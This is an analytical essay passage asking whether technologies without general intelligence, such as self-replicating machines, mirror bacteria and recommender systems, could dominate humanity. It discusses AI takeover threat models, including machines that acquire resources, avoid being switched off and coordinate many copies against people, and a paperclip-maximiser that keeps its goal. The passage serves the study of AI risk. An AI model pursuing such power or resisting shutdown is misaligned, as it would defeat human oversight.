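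A technology could be prepotent without dominating humanity. For example, one that permanently poisoned the atmosphere and then broke down would meet both conditions for prepotence but leave nothing in control. Critch and Krueger think most prepotent technologies would be deadly unless their makers took great care, because people need a narrow range of temperatures, air pressures and foods, while machines can already work under the ocean and on Mars. They also accept that people might still be able to steer a prepotent technology they could no longer stop, and so keep some say over the conditions they live in.

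The clause about unanimous agreement also makes prepotence a demanding standard, because a harmful technology that people could abandon together is not prepotent, even if they never agree to do so. Critch and Krueger have a separate category for AI that leads humanity to extinction even though people could have prevented it at every point. People living under such a technology might feel that never agreeing to stop it is much like being unable to.

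Samuel Butler had already connected the two in 1863, in "Darwin among the Machines", a letter to a New Zealand newspaper. He argued that machines were evolving quickly with people's help, and that more and more people were spending their lives tending them. He expected self-regulation to do for machines what intellect had done for people. He wanted every machine destroyed, and added that if this was impossible in the present state of human affairs, people's servitude had already begun. Critch and Krueger's condition is stricter, since people who depend on their machines too much to give them up could still destroy them if they all agreed to.

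### Where power comes from

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI is a "normal technology", which people can and should keep under control. They think people debating AI focus too much on intelligence and too little on power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". People today have much the same brains and bodies as their distant ancestors, but only modern people can change the climate.

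For most of their existence, humans had little more control over the world than other large animals did. The technologies that changed this began to accumulate only in the last few thousand years, much too recently for an increase in inborn intelligence to explain the change. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from knowledge that other people worked out and passed on, and from banks, communications and other ways of coordinating with strangers.

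Intelligence also gives people less power over one another than one might expect. Grace cites a very rough estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. An AI system somewhat cleverer than any person should therefore not be expected to match what a whole society can do. Grace doesn't find this very reassuring, because she expects AI systems to be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating.

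These examples show that general intelligence is not enough for power, but they don't show that power is possible without it. Everyone who added to humanity's stock of knowledge was generally intelligent, and chimpanzees have never built up anything similar. Only examples of powerful things without intelligence could show that power doesn't require it.

Biology provides an example of dominance without general intelligence. More than two billion years ago, photosynthesising bacteria began to fill the atmosphere with oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life then alive. They changed the planet at least as much as people have, and nothing could stop them. They did this by multiplying, without understanding what they were doing. However, the change took many millions of years, and their competitors couldn't plan a response.

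Speed is another source of power, and even a quite simple machine could act too fast for people to stop it. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned, in a passage that Critch and Krueger quote, about machines whose action is so "fast and irrevocable" that people lack the information to intervene before it is complete.

A technology can also be powerful because of its position. A cheap timer wired to a nuclear weapon has more power to destroy than any chess engine because of what somebody connected it to. Grace points out that an AI system's power would likewise depend on the role, relationships and rights that society allowed it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will keep getting more capable, but think people can stop capable systems from becoming too powerful, for example by giving each one access only to what its job requires.

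People can also make the opposite mistake and give a lot of power to a system that isn't very capable. They may even prefer such a system, because one with a narrow, familiar job is easier to trust. Grace expects employers to hesitate before relying on AI agents whose values they can't check. A company might therefore put a scheduling program in charge of something it wouldn't hand over to an agent that makes its own plans.

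### Why people are hard to dominate

The case for thinking that dominance does require general intelligence starts from the fact that people adapt. If one response to a threat fails, they try another. Suppose each attempt to stop a technology has a probability p of working, and the attempts are independent. The technology survives n attempts with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt to defeat a technology has a 10% chance of succeeding, the technology has a 35% chance of surviving ten attempts but only a 0.5% chance of surviving fifty. A technology that always behaves in the same way should therefore lose eventually. To keep its power, it would have to handle attempts that its designers never prepared it for. These could involve physics, law, money, biology or persuasion, so a technology able to handle all of them would seem to need something close to general intelligence.

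Simple systems are bad at adapting to change. Grace imagines a machine made of a huge number of fixed reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It might tidy a house reliably, but we shouldn't expect it to find a new way to do so when circumstances change. Real systems have similar limits. Automated trading probably contributed to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in American share prices, and regulators responded with new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically. The trading programs had acted faster than any person could, but they had no way to oppose the new rules.

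In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) offers a more general version of this view. He thinks the danger comes from combining three properties: autonomy (acting independently), generality (a broad and adaptable range of tasks) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He thinks that only people currently combine all three at a high level, and that this makes them so effective. A chess program may play moves that no person could predict, but it only plays chess. A system that combines superhuman levels of all three could replace people altogether, and Aguirre thinks nobody could control it.

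Aguirre thinks systems that lack at least one of the three properties can still be very disruptive, but that they pose "risks we can govern". He therefore proposes that developers of systems with all three be strictly liable for any harm, and that developers of more limited systems have some protection from this liability. If a narrow technology could dominate people, such a law would encourage companies to build some of the systems it ought to restrict.

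Aguirre's argument partly depends on his definition of narrow AI as AI whose range of behaviour is predictable. Such a system won't surprise people by starting to do a different kind of thing. But people can know exactly what kind of thing a technology does and still be unable to stop it from doing too much of it, just as they can know how a forest fire behaves and still be unable to contain it.

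The standard argument that AI could take over is also about machines with broad abilities. Bostrom and others argue that a sufficiently intelligent machine would have reasons to acquire resources, improve itself and avoid being switched off, because these help achieve almost any final goal. A machine much cleverer than people could then invent weapons, break into computers and manipulate politicians, and would make new plans when people blocked the old ones.

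Machines would not have to be cleverer than people to dominate them if there were enough machines. Training a model on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating one. K2-Horizon, the open model described earlier, trained on about 17 trillion tokens, so the same amount of arithmetic could generate about 51 trillion, enough to run about 160,000 copies for a year, each writing ten tokens a second continuously. K2-Horizon is not human-level, but the company that first trained a human-level system could probably run a very large number of copies at once. If the copies worked together against people, they could out-think any single opponent and do many things in parallel.

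Both versions describe ways in which general intelligence could be enough for dominance, but they don't show that it is necessary. The case that it is necessary has to rest on the adaptation argument, which has its own weaknesses.

The formula above has the same form as LeCun's formula for accumulating errors, and it also assumes independence. But people's attempts may all fail for the same reason. If every way of removing a technology would also cut off food or medicine for millions of people, a government that rejects the first plan will probably reject later ones too. Every attempt might then have close to zero chance of success, however inventive people are.

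People may also have too little time to make many attempts to stop a technology. Anything that doubles every day grows about a billionfold in 30 days. If governments need a month to notice a problem and agree on a response, they may get only one or two chances. A technology that becomes dominant this quickly doesn't need to handle unfamiliar countermeasures, although it still has to stay dominant afterward.

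A technology can also adapt without being intelligent. Bacteria have no understanding of antibiotics, but they become resistant because a few happen to carry a helpful mutation and leave more descendants. This kind of evolution is usually slow and wasteful, and it can't plan several steps ahead. But if there are enough copies and they reproduce quickly enough, it can defeat responses that took people years to develop.

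Finally, a technology can adapt without general intelligence of its own if people change it. When users find a way to avoid an app's advertisements, the company's engineers use their own intelligence to change the app. Whether the app or the company has the power is debatable. People are still in control if the company's managers could change course, even if most users have no say. But if competition would ruin any company that changed course, it is much less obvious that anyone is in control.

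Corporations are a test of the adaptation argument for the same reason. Grace observes that the usual case for AI takeover would also apply to them, because they pursue goals, do things far beyond the ability of any individual, and seek power. Yet people use governments and other organisations to keep them more or less under control. This suggests that being more capable than any one person is not enough to defeat organised opposition. But corporations consist of people, who can leave, report crimes or refuse orders, so a technology that didn't rely on staff would be harder to restrain.

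So the adaptation argument shows just that a technology can dominate people only if something deals with their countermeasures, or if the technology prevents them from making many. General intelligence is the most flexible way to deal with countermeasures, but it isn't the only way, and it doesn't have to be in the technology itself.

### Does the standard case use "intelligence" in two senses?

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the standard case for AI takeover relies on an ambiguity in the word "intelligence". Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the case as follows:

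1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. (Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.)
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

They think both premises are true if each uses "intelligence" in the right sense. The first must mean *general* intelligence, the full range of human abilities at a higher level, because a system with less might not escape control. The second must mean *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. People with general intelligence can reflect on their goals and sometimes give them up for moral reasons, so a generally superintelligent machine should be able to as well. But if the premises use the word differently, the conclusion doesn't follow.

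Müller and Cannon then ask whether instrumental intelligence could be enough for both premises. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, is superhuman at the game and takes no account of human welfare, but it threatens nobody because it has no information about anything beyond the board. In a thought experiment by Steve Omohundro, a computer told to play the best possible chess works out that it needs electricity and more computing power. Müller and Cannon extend this to a machine that kills everyone to make sure of winning. To get that far, the machine has to consider the world outside the game. They ask why a machine that can do this would be unable to step back from its goal and consider whether chess is worth killing for.

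Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out orders, and the problem stays the same throughout the fight. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose one battle to win the war. They call this moving between "frames" and regard it as an important feature of general intelligence.

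This is perhaps the best statement of the adaptation argument, because it explains why great skill within one frame doesn't produce power outside it. But the example counts against their conclusion about goals. When the general gives up a battle to win the war, she changes her plan but keeps her final goal. She could do this brilliantly all her life without ever asking whether her country's war was just. So the ability to move between frames seems separable from the willingness to revise one's deepest aims.

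The mathematician Olle Häggström gives a similar but more detailed reply in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Suppose a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips considers whether it should protect ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips. Switching would normally lead to fewer paperclips, so the machine keeps its original goal. It can reflect on its goals, but doing so rarely changes them.

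There are exceptions. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that threatens to destroy the machine and every paperclip it finds. If the machine agrees to care about ecosystems instead of paperclips, the other AI will preserve a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The machine then rewrites its goal, because that results in more paperclips.

Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary that a Go-playing AI could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "killing all humans has negative utility". Häggström replies that the machine could consider both thoughts but might reject the second as false, just as a more intelligent agent is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means "fewer games won", a clever machine will see that killing people does not have negative utility as long as it wins just as many games.

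According to Häggström, Müller and Cannon's objection would succeed if some moral truths held for every agent, whatever its goals, if any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and if discovering them made the agent act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold but can't rule it out. He also admits that part of his argument is circular, because it assumes that a superintelligent machine can have a stable final goal such as making paperclips. Even if all three conditions held, people might not be safe. If the true morality required as much pleasure as possible, a machine that obeyed it might replace people with something that felt more pleasure per kilogram.

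Häggström's argument is the stronger one here. Enough clever people have terrible aims to show that reasoning well doesn't reliably lead to good goals, and the conclusion is only that there is a risk. How large the risk is is a separate question. The Effective Altruism Forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that Bostrom's arguments show only that an intelligent machine *could* have hostile goals, while people who rely on them often write as if such goals were likely.

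Both sides accept that instrumental intelligence can be broad, and this is the important point for the question of dominance. Häggström's paperclip machine understands threats, bargains and physics, which it must do to take over the world. He shows that a machine could have broad abilities without good goals, but this doesn't establish that a narrow machine could take over. Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do enormous, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly, but they don't discuss whether it could keep control afterwards. Neither side's argument applies to a virus or a market, because these have no final goal to reconsider.

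### Four questions to ask of any technology

None of these authors offers a test for whether a particular technology could dominate humanity, but their arguments suggest four questions:

1. *Does it gain resources?* These could be energy, materials, money, computers or people's time. A technology could cause a catastrophe without gaining any, but to hold power for long it would have to replace at least what it uses up.
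2. *Does it keep itself going without people?* If it needs them for power, repairs or spare parts, they can stop it by withholding these.
3. *Does it withstand countermeasures?* It has to survive deliberate and varied attempts to stop it, including new ones. This corresponds to Critch and Krueger's second condition.
4. *Does it hold its position as conditions change?* Resources run out, rival technologies appear and the climate shifts, even if nobody is trying to stop it. This separates lasting control from a brief victory.

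Here is how some simple cases come out:

| | Gains resources | Keeps going without people | Withstands countermeasures | Holds its position as conditions change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | No | No | No | No |
| Bomb that makes the Earth uninhabitable | No | No | Yes, once it has exploded | No |
| Electricity grid | Yes, because people extend it | No | No, though giving it up would be very costly | Yes, because people adapt it |
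| Superintelligent machine that has taken over (hypothetical) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The bomb causes a catastrophe without dominating anyone. The grid is harder to judge, because both of its positive answers depend on work that people do. If people could stop doing such work tomorrow with bearable consequences, they are still in control. If they could stop only by all agreeing at once, the technology is not prepotent, but it may dominate them for as long as they fail to agree. A technology can therefore fail the second question and still be a serious candidate for dominance, provided that people have no realistic way to withdraw their help.

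The questions also call for different kinds of evidence. Laboratory measurements of how fast something grows help only with the first. Testing the third requires opponents who are free to invent new tactics, because a system can beat its usual opponents and still lose to an unfamiliar attack, as some superhuman game-playing programs have. The fourth is the hardest to test in advance because it concerns conditions that may not arise for decades. History can help a little by showing how similar technologies or organisms fared when their surroundings changed.

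Self-replicators are the best candidates for passing all four questions without intelligence, because they can gain resources by copying themselves and adapt by evolving. Markets and recommender systems would depend on people for upkeep and much of their adaptation. A system that is superhuman in one domain would have to use that skill to gain resources and defences outside that domain. Dominance would not require general intelligence if any of these could pass all four questions without people's help. If they could pass only while people kept solving their problems, general intelligence would still be necessary, but people would already be providing it.

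## Self-replicating machines and mirror bacteria

A machine that copies itself could gain enormous resources without understanding anything, because every copy can make more copies. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described such a machine in *Engines of Creation*, a book about building things atom by atom. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes the passage at length. Drexler's replicator is made of about a billion atoms and has tiny arms and a tape of instructions. It handles a million atoms a second, so it builds a copy in 1,000 seconds, about as long as a fast-growing bacterium takes to divide.

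Ten hours is long enough for 36 rounds of copying. The original machine alone would make 36 copies in that time, but if every copy also copies itself, there are 2ⁿ machines after n rounds, or about 69 billion after 36. Drexler added that the machines would weigh a ton in less than a day. A machine of a billion carbon atoms weighs about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, so reaching a ton takes 66 doublings, or about 18 hours. With unlimited materials, the machines would outweigh all life on Earth some 12 hours later.

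In this example the replicator floats in a bottle of chemicals and would have to stop copying itself when the chemicals ran out. Drexler worried about replicators that could live outside the bottle. He warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread on the wind and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This became known as the grey goo problem.

How dangerous a self-replicator is depends less on how fast it can copy itself than on what would stop it. Even an ordinary bacterium, dividing every 20 minutes, would have descendants heavier than the Earth in under two days if nothing held them back. In billions of years this has never happened, because bacteria run out of food and other organisms eat them.

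### Energy, heat and grey goo

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, made the first quantitative study of what would stop grey goo. He estimated that the smallest plausible replicator would have about 70 million atoms and need at least 100 seconds to reproduce. In the best case its total mass would grow as

M(t) = M₀ · e^(t/τ),

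where M₀ is the starting mass and τ is the reproduction time. With τ = 100 seconds, one machine could turn all the carbon in living things into copies of itself in about two hours. Freitas then looked at why this wouldn't happen.

Replicators need energy, and ordinary rock contains almost none that they could use. They would have to consume living things, which supply both energy and carbon. They also need the right mixture of elements. The nanomachine designs Freitas examined contain 4% to 8% sulfur by weight, but living matter contains only about 0.2%. Gathering enough sulfur could make reproduction up to 41 times slower.

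Waste heat is a tighter limit. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of replicators would release about 100 million joules. The Earth's living things weigh roughly 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, so converting them all would release about 5 × 10²³ joules. The planet can lose this heat only by radiating it into space, at a rate of

P = 4πR²εσT⁴.

Here R is the Earth's radius, T is its surface temperature in kelvins, σ is a physical constant and ε measures how well the surface radiates. Warming the surface by 4°C raises P by about 10¹⁶ watts. At that rate, radiating the heat away would take 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months. Freitas concluded that people would have time to notice the warming and respond, and that faster replicators would be even easier to detect because they would run hotter.

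This limits how fast grey goo could spread without being noticed, but it doesn't keep the damage to a safe level. By Freitas's figures, replicators that heated the surface to the boiling point of water could consume the biosphere in about 12 days, though people would notice before then. He also considered machines that release only a thousandth as much heat, which could spread a thousand times faster at the same temperature, but nobody has a design for one.

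In a reply to Freitas, McCluskey also pointed out that replicators could destroy living matter without converting all of it. They could cut most of it into pieces and postpone the part of the process that releases more heat. If the cutting took 1% of the energy, Freitas's 20 months would shrink to about six days. His estimate is most reliable for replicators that consume everything they reach, which are not necessarily the most dangerous kind.

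Freitas thought that being ready to stop the machines mattered more than any physical limit. Disabling a replicator should take much less energy than building one, which favours the defenders if they have prepared. He recommended using satellites to monitor the Earth's surface for hot spots, long-term research on defences, and an immediate international moratorium on building free-living replicators from nonbiological parts. He thought such machines were very unlikely to arise by accident, because a machine that could digest every kind of living matter would require a complicated design and years of deliberate work.

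In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler questioned why anyone would build a replicator that could live in the wild, since it would have to find its own materials, break them down and power itself. A factory built from nanomachines would be simpler and more efficient because it could stay in one place and receive purified chemicals, electricity and instructions from outside. Capacity could still grow exponentially if each factory built another, but growth would stop as soon as people cut off the supplies.

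In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler complained that fear of runaway machines had distracted people from more serious issues, including strategic competition over nanotechnology. He and Phoenix make a good case that manufacturers have no reason to build a free-living replicator. Their argument applies less well to somebody who wants to cause harm, though they expected other weapons to be easier to make. More than twenty years later, nobody has built the factory or the replicator.

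### Why mirror bacteria might escape their enemies

Unlike Drexler's machines, bacteria already exist and can live in the wild. The concern is that mirror bacteria would lack most of the natural enemies that limit the numbers of ordinary bacteria.

Many molecules have a property called chirality, which means they come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. The two forms contain the same atoms with the same bonds, but neither can be rotated to match the other. All known life builds proteins from left-handed amino acids, and DNA and RNA from right-handed nucleotides. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every chiral molecule.

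Biological molecules often work by fitting together, so their handedness matters, as it does for gloves. People can taste left-handed glucose but can't get energy from it (The Straits Times, *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*). In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that immune systems might fail against mirror bacteria for the same kind of reason. Immune cells normally cut up an invader's proteins and display the pieces, which helps the body produce antibodies. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist this cutting and do not reliably trigger antibodies.

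Small numbers of bacteria regularly get into the body through damaged skin or the gut lining, and a healthy immune system usually clears them. A mirror bacterium that the immune system couldn't clear might multiply inside the body and kill its host. It wouldn't need special adaptations to humans, so the same species might also infect many animals and plants, whose defences seem to have similar weaknesses.

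Mirror bacteria would also face fewer threats in soil and water. The viruses that attack ordinary bacteria couldn't infect them, many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them, and most antibiotics that competing microbes produce might not work on them. Adamala and colleagues say they can't rule out a mirror bacterium that spreads through many ecosystems and causes lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

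The same mismatch would make life harder for the bacteria, because much of the food around them would have the wrong handedness. Whether they spread would depend on the balance of the two effects. If each cell divides at an average rate b and dies at an average rate d, a population that starts with N₀ cells grows as

N(t) = N₀ · e^((b − d)t).

As a hypothetical example, suppose an ordinary species has b = d = 1 per day, so its population is stable. A mirror version might find so little food that b falls to 0.2. If its lack of enemies reduces d to 0.1, its population will still double every week, and one cell will have over a million descendants in five months. If d falls only to 0.3, it will die out. A mirror bacterium could therefore grow slowly and still spread widely, but a lack of enemies doesn't guarantee that it would.

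### What is missing from the evidence

Nobody has made a mirror cell. Adamala and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the ability to make one was at least a decade away and would need large investments and major technical advances. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that it was 10 to 30 years away. Because no mirror cell exists, all the evidence on how one would behave is indirect. It comes from experiments on mirror molecules and from what biologists know about ordinary bacteria, immune systems and ecosystems.

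Scientific doubts mostly concern this gap. According to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British scientific advisers pointed out that a mirror structure might help a bacterium evade the immune system but also disrupt some of the ways bacteria infect normal cells. This objection is reasonable, since many harmful bacteria use proteins that have to fit molecules in the host. Adamala and colleagues reply, in effect, that a bacterium may not need those proteins if nothing stops it from multiplying. Without making a mirror cell, researchers can only partly determine which effect would be larger.

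Others accept that there may be a danger but question the timing of restrictions. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that scientists disagree about whether a ban makes sense at this stage. The case for delaying restrictions is stronger for mirror molecules than for mirror organisms, because the molecules can't reproduce. They could also make useful drugs, since the body breaks them down slowly. Adamala and colleagues want research on mirror molecules to continue without new restrictions.

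The warning is more credible because of who issued it. The 38 signatories include two Nobel laureates and some people who had previously seen mirror bacteria as a long-term goal, and most were sceptical at first that the risk was serious. Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall also oppose making mirror organisms, although they defend other controversial research. Wain-Hobson, in *More tedium to call out*, criticises them as fierce supporters of experiments that give pathogens new abilities. In June 2026 they applied their own test of risks and benefits to mirror organisms and concluded that making them fails it. None of this proves that the bacteria would be deadly. But anyone who sees even a small chance of disaster has little reason to take the risk, because mirror molecules can provide the main benefits.

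### The policy response

The 2024 warning led to meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore. According to KZ24, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned in 2026 that mirror cells could, in some scenarios, spread through people or the environment with potentially catastrophic results. The World Health Organization agrees that such cells are at least about a decade away.

A US policy dated 20 July 2026 bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which roughly means work that could make a biological agent more harmful. According to a footnote in the policy, published by the health department's preparedness agency (ASPR, 2026), this includes creating mirror organisms. Institutions that break the rules can lose their grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years (Mondaq, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts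 Certain International Projects*). The policy was due to take effect in mid-November, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026).

Many researchers have criticised the policy as too vague about ordinary pathogens. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, told reporters it could turn out too loose or too strict. The policy is much clearer about mirror organisms, but it controls only federal money. Huxiu reported in September that no government had yet made creating mirror organisms illegal, and that the White House would need Congress to pass a law before it could control privately funded research.

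RAND, an American policy institute, argued in July 2026 that the usual approach of regulating a technology as problems appear would not work for mirror life. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises RAND's reasons, which are that there may be few warning signs and that containment might become impossible with the first successful experiment. RAND wants the United States to work openly with China and other scientific powers, because secrecy or rival blocs could start the competition that everyone needs to avoid.

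### Would either replicator pass the four tests?

The table puts the previous section's four questions to grey goo and mirror bacteria, with two familiar replicators for comparison.

| | Gains resources | Keeps going without people | Withstands countermeasures | Holds its position as conditions change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey goo (hypothetical) | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Probably not, if it eats all its food |
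| Mirror bacterium (hypothetical) | Yes, if it finds enough food | Yes | Probably, once it is widespread | Probably, because it evolves |
| Rabbits in Australia | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Smallpox virus | Yes | No, because it lived only in people | No | Yes, until vaccination |

Grey goo has two weaknesses. First, engineers could make its instructions so resistant to copying errors that it hardly evolved, and a method that disabled one machine would then work on nearly all of them. Second, it would destroy its own food supply. A version that ran on sunlight could last much longer, and Drexler imagined artificial plants with leaves like solar cells that crowd out real ones. But sunlight delivers energy much more slowly than living tissue does, so this version would probably spread more slowly and leave people more time to respond.

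A mirror bacterium would be harder to get rid of. People might develop mirror antibiotics or resistant crops, but Adamala and colleagues think these could protect only a fraction of what was at risk, because nobody could use them throughout the world's soils, oceans and wild animals. The bacteria would also evolve and diversify as they spread. Safeguards built into the first cells, such as a need for a nutrient not found in nature, could fail through evolution or human error, or someone could remove them.

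Smallpox had killed people for many centuries, but the virus lived only in humans, so vaccinating enough of them wiped it out by 1980. Vaccinating people would not wipe out a bacterium that also lived in soil and many other species.

Rabbits are a closer comparison. A settler released about two dozen in the Australian state of Victoria in 1859, and by the middle of the twentieth century there were hundreds of millions. Australians tried fences, poison and hunting. In 1950 they released a virus that killed most of the rabbits, but the survivors passed on their resistance and numbers recovered. Generally intelligent people, backed by a government, have still not managed to remove animals that understood none of these efforts. The rabbits would be prepotent if they also met Critch and Krueger's standard of impact.

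### Spreading everywhere without ruling anything

A replicator that is impossible to remove does not necessarily dominate people. Rabbits damage farms and drive out native species in Australia, but Australians can live well in spite of them. To dominate, a replicator would also have to determine the conditions people live under. Whether a mirror bacterium did so would depend on how much harm it caused.

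If mirror bacteria killed everyone, it would be a catastrophe but not domination, because there would be no people left to dominate, though the bacteria might survive for a billion years. Bacteria that only caused a treatable disease would be another invasive species. It is harder to classify a case in which people survived, but could permanently grow food only in sealed buildings and go outdoors only with protection. The bacteria would then determine where people could live, what they could eat and perhaps how many of them there could be.

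This would count as dominance, but of a limited kind, because a replicator could put a hard limit on humanity's future without controlling what people did within it. Unlike a dictator, bacteria have no goals and can't notice resistance or punish it. The survivors could still choose their own laws, beliefs and projects in whatever space they had left, and they might eventually expand that space, since evolution can't plan ahead.

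Replication can partly substitute for intelligence, because a huge, evolving population can outlast countermeasures that destroy most of its members. But people would still have to design or build the first grey goo machine or mirror bacterium. The time before they do is the best chance to stop either threat, and for mirror bacteria it may be the only good one. People can study the danger, debate it and correct a weak policy many times before the first mirror cell exists, but they might have only a few attempts to stop one that had escaped and begun to spread.

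Adamala and colleagues suggest studying how mirror molecules interact with immune systems, which could also reduce uncertainty about the danger without requiring anyone to make mirror cells. If immune systems recognised and destroyed a wide range of these molecules, the case for a global disaster would be much weaker. If the immune systems of many species failed to respond, a mirror bacterium would be a more plausible example of an unstoppable technology with no intelligence.

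## Recommender systems, markets and the gradual replacement of people

Rabbits spread across Australia despite people's efforts to stop them, and mirror bacteria would spread in the same way. Recommender systems and markets, by contrast, exist only because people build, use and pay for them. If they ever dominated humanity, it would be because people kept running them to avoid the harm that stopping would cause.

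David Chapman, a writer with a doctorate in AI, describes software that wrecks politics by choosing what people read. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy, a culture and a state that gradually stop depending on people. Chapman's scenario requires much less machine intelligence, and researchers have tested parts of it.

### How a feed ranks what people see

In *Better without AI* (2023), Chapman is interested in dangers worse than everyday unfairness but short of human extinction. In one of his scenarios, which needs only slightly better technology than existed when he wrote it, companies use recommender systems to choose posts and text generators to write them, and tune both to hold people's attention. Political anger holds it very well. People become activists, their activism provokes the other side, and the conflict grows into a world war, even though the software has no concept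 of a party or a war. Chapman deliberately made parts of the story absurd, but the mechanism behind it is real.

Ivan Vendrov, in an interview with the forecasting group Sentinel, calls a recommender system "a prosthetic for your attention". YouTube has billions of videos, and its system reduces them to between one and five that it predicts a user will like. A social media feed typically does this in four steps:

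1. A fast, simple program collects perhaps 1,500 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some that similar users liked.
2. A neural network estimates the probability pⱼ that the user will respond to each post in various ways, such as liking it, replying to it or reporting it.
3. The program multiplies each probability by a weight wⱼ that the company has chosen, and adds up the results: score = Σ wⱼpⱼ.
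4. The app shows the posts with the highest scores and records what the user does. Those records become training data for the network.

In 2023 Twitter, now called X, published the weights it used to rank posts. A like was worth 0.5, a reply 13.5 and a request to see less of something −74. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's photo and a 1% chance of replying to it. The photo scores 0.5 × 0.2 + 13.5 × 0.01 ≈ 0.24. The same user has a 5% chance of liking a political insult, a 6% chance of replying to it and a 0.5% chance of asking to see less. The insult scores 0.025 + 0.81 − 0.37 ≈ 0.47, so it appears first, although the user is much less likely to like it. If the company cut the weight for replies to 3, the photo would score 0.13 and the insult about −0.17, so the photo would appear first.

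Smitha Milli and colleagues found this kind of effect on the real site in 2023. Of the political posts Twitter's algorithm selected, 46% expressed hostility towards the other side, compared with 38% in a feed sorted by time. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose.

A feed can also distort the behaviour it measures. Pluralistic (2026), Cory Doctorow's blog, relays the data scientist Jeff Leek's explanation of how a varied catalogue narrows to one option. The system shows more of whatever people pick most often, so they pick it more, and the system counts the extra picks as further evidence that they want it.

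Suppose a user likes two topics equally and clicks on half of what appears from each. The feed happens to start with 55% of posts on the first topic, so that topic gets 55% of the clicks. If the program then shows each topic in proportion to the square of its clicks, the first topic's share rises to 60%, then 69%, 83%, 96% and 99.8%. The user's tastes haven't changed, but anyone reading the click records could mistake them for an overwhelming preference. Counting clicks per view, or regularly showing some posts at random, would prevent this.

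The user's tastes may change too, and a program can then get more clicks by changing them. Suppose someone clicks on 10% of ordinary news stories and, at first, only 8% of angry ones, but each angry story they see raises the second figure by 0.1 percentage points. A program that maximises the chance of the next click will start with ordinary news. Over 100 views, though, ordinary news gets 10 clicks and angry stories get about 13, so a program that maximises total clicks will show angry stories. It can do this without understanding anger, as long as it has enough records to find that this sequence of posts produces more clicks.

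Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks recommenders already make people more predictable and therefore easier to satisfy. According to Computing's *Social media*, he said in his BBC Reith Lectures that these algorithms have changed what people take in more successfully than any dictator. He also pointed out that corporations protect the algorithms, which do not know that people exist.

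### What happens when researchers change the feed

If Chapman's mechanism is powerful, changing people's feeds should change their politics. In 2023 researchers published the first results of large experiments run with Meta around the 2020 American election. In one, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave a random group of users a feed sorted by time instead of the usual ranked one for three months. The experiment covered about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. The feed sorted by time led people to use the apps less and see more political content, but had no significant effect on how polarised they were or how much they knew about politics.

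In a second experiment, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed some of 23,000 Facebook users about a third less content from like-minded sources. They detected no change in any of the eight political attitudes they had planned to measure. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to stop using Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the election, and the effect on polarisation was close to zero.

In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out a weakness in these results. Guess's group had compared the feed sorted by time with Meta's ordinary ranked feed while the ranked feed was under emergency measures, introduced around the election to reduce misinformation.

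A later experiment on X, run without the company's help, did find an effect. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) studied 1,256 users for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democracy, and moved them up or down the feed. *Science* published the study in November 2025.

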